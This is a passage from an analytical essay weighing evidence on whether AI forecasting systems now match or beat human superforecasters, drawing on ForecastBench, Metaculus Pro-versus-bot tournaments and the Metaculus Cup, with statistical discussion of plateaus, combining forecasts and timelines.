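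Its last objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants the price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Copying clearly helps simple systems. Without the prices, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on market questions, barely better than the 50 they would have got by always answering 50%. With the prices they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by submitting the prices unchanged.

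*The copier line* tested 527 entries against the market prices the forecasters had seen. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the price, and none was demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Superforecasters used the prices too, and one wrote that a market price of 36% seemed "about right". Copying can't explain why Cassi's system matched the superforecasters, because a pure copier would have finished below both.

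In a survey that the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one of the superforecasters surveyed, who noted that developers enter many systems every two weeks, so one system will eventually pass the human score by chance. This is a good reason to wait and see whether the top system keeps its position on new questions.

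### Metaculus's Pros and bots

Metaculus has run a comparison that avoids most of these problems. It pays a team of ten "Pro forecasters", selected for their records on the site, to answer some of the same questions as AI systems ("bots") at almost the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the January to April 2026 tournament. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots forecast in the last hour and a half and could not see what the Pros had said. Metaculus chose the ten members of the bot team by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team by being lucky on the shared ones.

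The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/p), where b is the probability the bot team gave to what happened, p is the probability the Pro team gave it, and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 0 means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
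| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −1.25, less than a year later, the bots gave it about 69%.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result, with a p-value of 0.935. The range in the table follows from that p-value and is wider than the spring range. So although the summer score is closer to zero, it is weaker evidence that the teams are equally good.

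Individual Pros kept more of their lead. In spring, nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helped the bots a lot. In spring, the best bot scored −4.5 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the result worse, and a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.

These results weaken Good Judgment's case. In July it cited Metaculus's Pros, who it said had led AI in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". In September, Metaculus published its analysis of the spring competition, in which that margin had almost disappeared. The Pros were a new team and worked together, so the near-tie can't be explained by an old human baseline or by forecasters working alone.

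The tournament is an imperfect test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Geopolitics was one of many subjects, which also included car deliveries, petrol prices and global temperatures. In spring the bots led by 3.5 points on numerical questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. The samples are too small to prove a pattern, but this is what one would expect if AI were better at looking up figures than at judging politics. The short deadlines also prevented the Pros from updating their forecasts over weeks or months, which was a large part of superforecasters' work in the Good Judgment Project.

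### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and AI systems compete individually on about fifty questions over four months. In spring 2026 humans took the top two places and a system from the startup Preseen came third. On 5 September an AI system won the summer Cup, the first time one had done so. The Hindustan Times reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

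Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that every such competition involves "a heavy dose of luck", and the Pros' individual scores show roughly how much. Over 99 questions in spring, each Pro's average score had a margin of error of 6 to 8 points, while less than 5 points separated the best Pro from the ninth. With half as many questions, the margins would be about 40% wider. The Cup's scoring differs slightly because it also rewards being right early, but one season still can't reliably rank forecasters of similar ability.

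The results were unstable. Preseen's system came third in spring and missed the top five in summer. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recorded the standings on 20 August, when AI systems were first, fourth and fifth. Two weeks later they were first, second and fifth. In August they held five of the top ten places. If those ten contestants had been equally skilled, there would have been a 50% chance of an AI system finishing first and a 22% chance of AI systems taking the top two places.

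The human field was also weaker than its size suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 1,130 people entered the spring Cup, but only 54 forecasters answered more than three quarters of the questions. A simple bot run by Metaculus came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but below the middle of the regular ones. The Cup shows that a cheap AI system can compete with good individual forecasters, but it is much weaker evidence about how AI compares with the best human teams.

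### Whether AI is leveling off

Both sides expected a rough tie at some point, so parity alone doesn't settle their dispute. In July, Alexander put the best AI systems at about 31 on his scale and the top Pros at 36, and he expected parity in about six months. Metaculus (2026) had projected in February that AI could surpass the Pros by mid-2027.

The Metaculus series shows a slight sign of a plateau. The bots gained about 19 points in the roughly nine months before the spring tournament. At that rate they would have been about 7 points ahead of the Pros by summer, just outside the range consistent with the summer result. But this compares only two intervals, and some of the first gain probably came from fixing obvious mistakes, which can happen only once. A team can also catch up quickly by copying good forecasters, then slow down when there is nobody left to copy.

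If the scores stay level for several years, the reason could be a ceiling, but AI systems could also stop near the human level because they rely on human writing and market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the little-known publisher Vaticinus Research, supports the second explanation. It examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that the general-purpose models added almost nothing to what was already in the price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters in the 2024 round added about ten times as much as the test required.

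That result may not apply to specialised systems, which search for evidence and combine many forecasts. In a test on 400 past questions, *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* found one AI method that significantly beat a baseline built on crowd estimates. The method's adjusted score was 71.0, and the superforecaster median was 70.9. Tests on past questions are less convincing than live ones, because a model may have learned the answers in training or may find traces of them online. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, has been betting real money against prices on Kalshi and made about 6% between June and September. A system that only copied prices would not be expected to make a profit, but this one could easily be luck, since it comes from three months of one company's trading.

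Metaculus's own simple bots, which all use the same prompt with different models, had reached the limit of their method by spring. The bot using GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 against the others, and the bot using o3, which had won the same comparison a year earlier, scored 8.5. In the full tournament, 17 bots finished above the best simple bot, most of them with more elaborate methods of research and aggregation, so the small gain from o3 to GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that better models no longer make better forecasts. Letting the same model reason for longer also improved its score in all eight pairs that Metaculus tested.

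If an AI system that saw no market prices or human forecasts still converged on the same probabilities as the Pros, a shared ceiling would become more plausible.

### What it would mean if AI pulled ahead

A lasting AI lead would prove that the human team's forecasts could have been more accurate, but it would not show what the team had been missing. De Neufville, a superforecaster who works with Preseen, thinks AI's advantage comes more from speed and thoroughness than from judgment. He also thinks the systems still have flaws their developers can fix, so they are probably not near their own ceiling.

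Suppose he is right, and an AI system wins because it checks every relevant database while the Pros check the ten most promising ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would still be wrong, since it is about who forecasts better, not why. But they could still be right that people are as good as any machine at turning a given body of evidence into a probability. The machine's extra accuracy would then come from having more evidence. Researchers could test this by giving the human team everything the AI system had found. Any gap that remained would show that the AI was better at judging what the evidence meant, and not only at gathering it.

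Older comparisons suggest that judgment used to matter a lot. In the last quarter of 2024, Metaculus found that the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated, and that the Pros won because they were better at telling apart events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Since then, bot makers have concentrated on research. Metaculus advises them to work on finding information rather than on reasoning, and several bot makers named the quality of research as their main bottleneck. This fits de Neufville's account, but the underlying models also improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the bots' progress came from reading more.

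### Combining people and AI

Another test for headroom is whether an average of AI and human forecasts reliably beats both, which can happen even if neither side outperforms the other. Good Judgment argues that the best approach is "Superforecasters plus AI", but it gives no figures for the combination. In Ming's small pilot, the few people who argued with an AI model did better than any of the models alone, but they were not top forecasters. ForecastBench can't yet be used for this test because the superforecasters and the current AI systems have not answered the same questions.

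By a rough estimate, an average of the Pros' and bots' forecasts in Metaculus's spring tournament would have scored about the same as the Pros alone. Suppose the Pros gave 80% to what happened and the bots gave 60%. Their scores on that question would be 29 points apart, but the average forecast of 70% would score only about 1 point above the midpoint of their scores. The 95% range for the spring result implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points per question. Averaging their forecasts would therefore have beaten the midpoint by less than 1 point, and the Pros beat it by 0.6 points.

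Simply averaging the Pros' and bots' forecasts would have gained little in spring. This mildly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because two groups with very different methods made similar forecasts and earned similar scores, but it falls well short of showing a ceiling. The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, while the bots often won by more when they did win, so the teams may have had different strengths. A formula that gave more weight to the team likely to do better on each question could beat a simple average. Extremizing might also help if the teams had different information, as it did for ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus has the data to test both methods.

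### How long an answer might take

In July 2026 Alexander expected the answer to be fairly clear by summer 2027 and decisive by summer 2028. Whether that timeline is realistic depends on how large a lead we want to detect.

Metaculus runs about three of these tournaments a year, with around 100 shared questions in the spring one. If the others are of similar size, two years would give about 600 questions. The margin of error would then be between 1.5 and 2.6 points, depending on whether scores varied as much as in spring or in summer. Either margin would be small enough to detect an AI team that typically gave the actual outcome a 73% probability when the Pros gave it 70%. Bringing the margin down to 1 point would take about 1,300 questions, or more than four years of tournaments, even at the lower level of variation.

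Two years should therefore be enough to reveal the kind of lead Alexander expects. If AI is better by only a point or so, the contests may still be inconclusive in 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably say that such a lead is not meaningful. The human teams will probably use AI more and more, so the organisers would need to keep at least one team that works with only simple tools.
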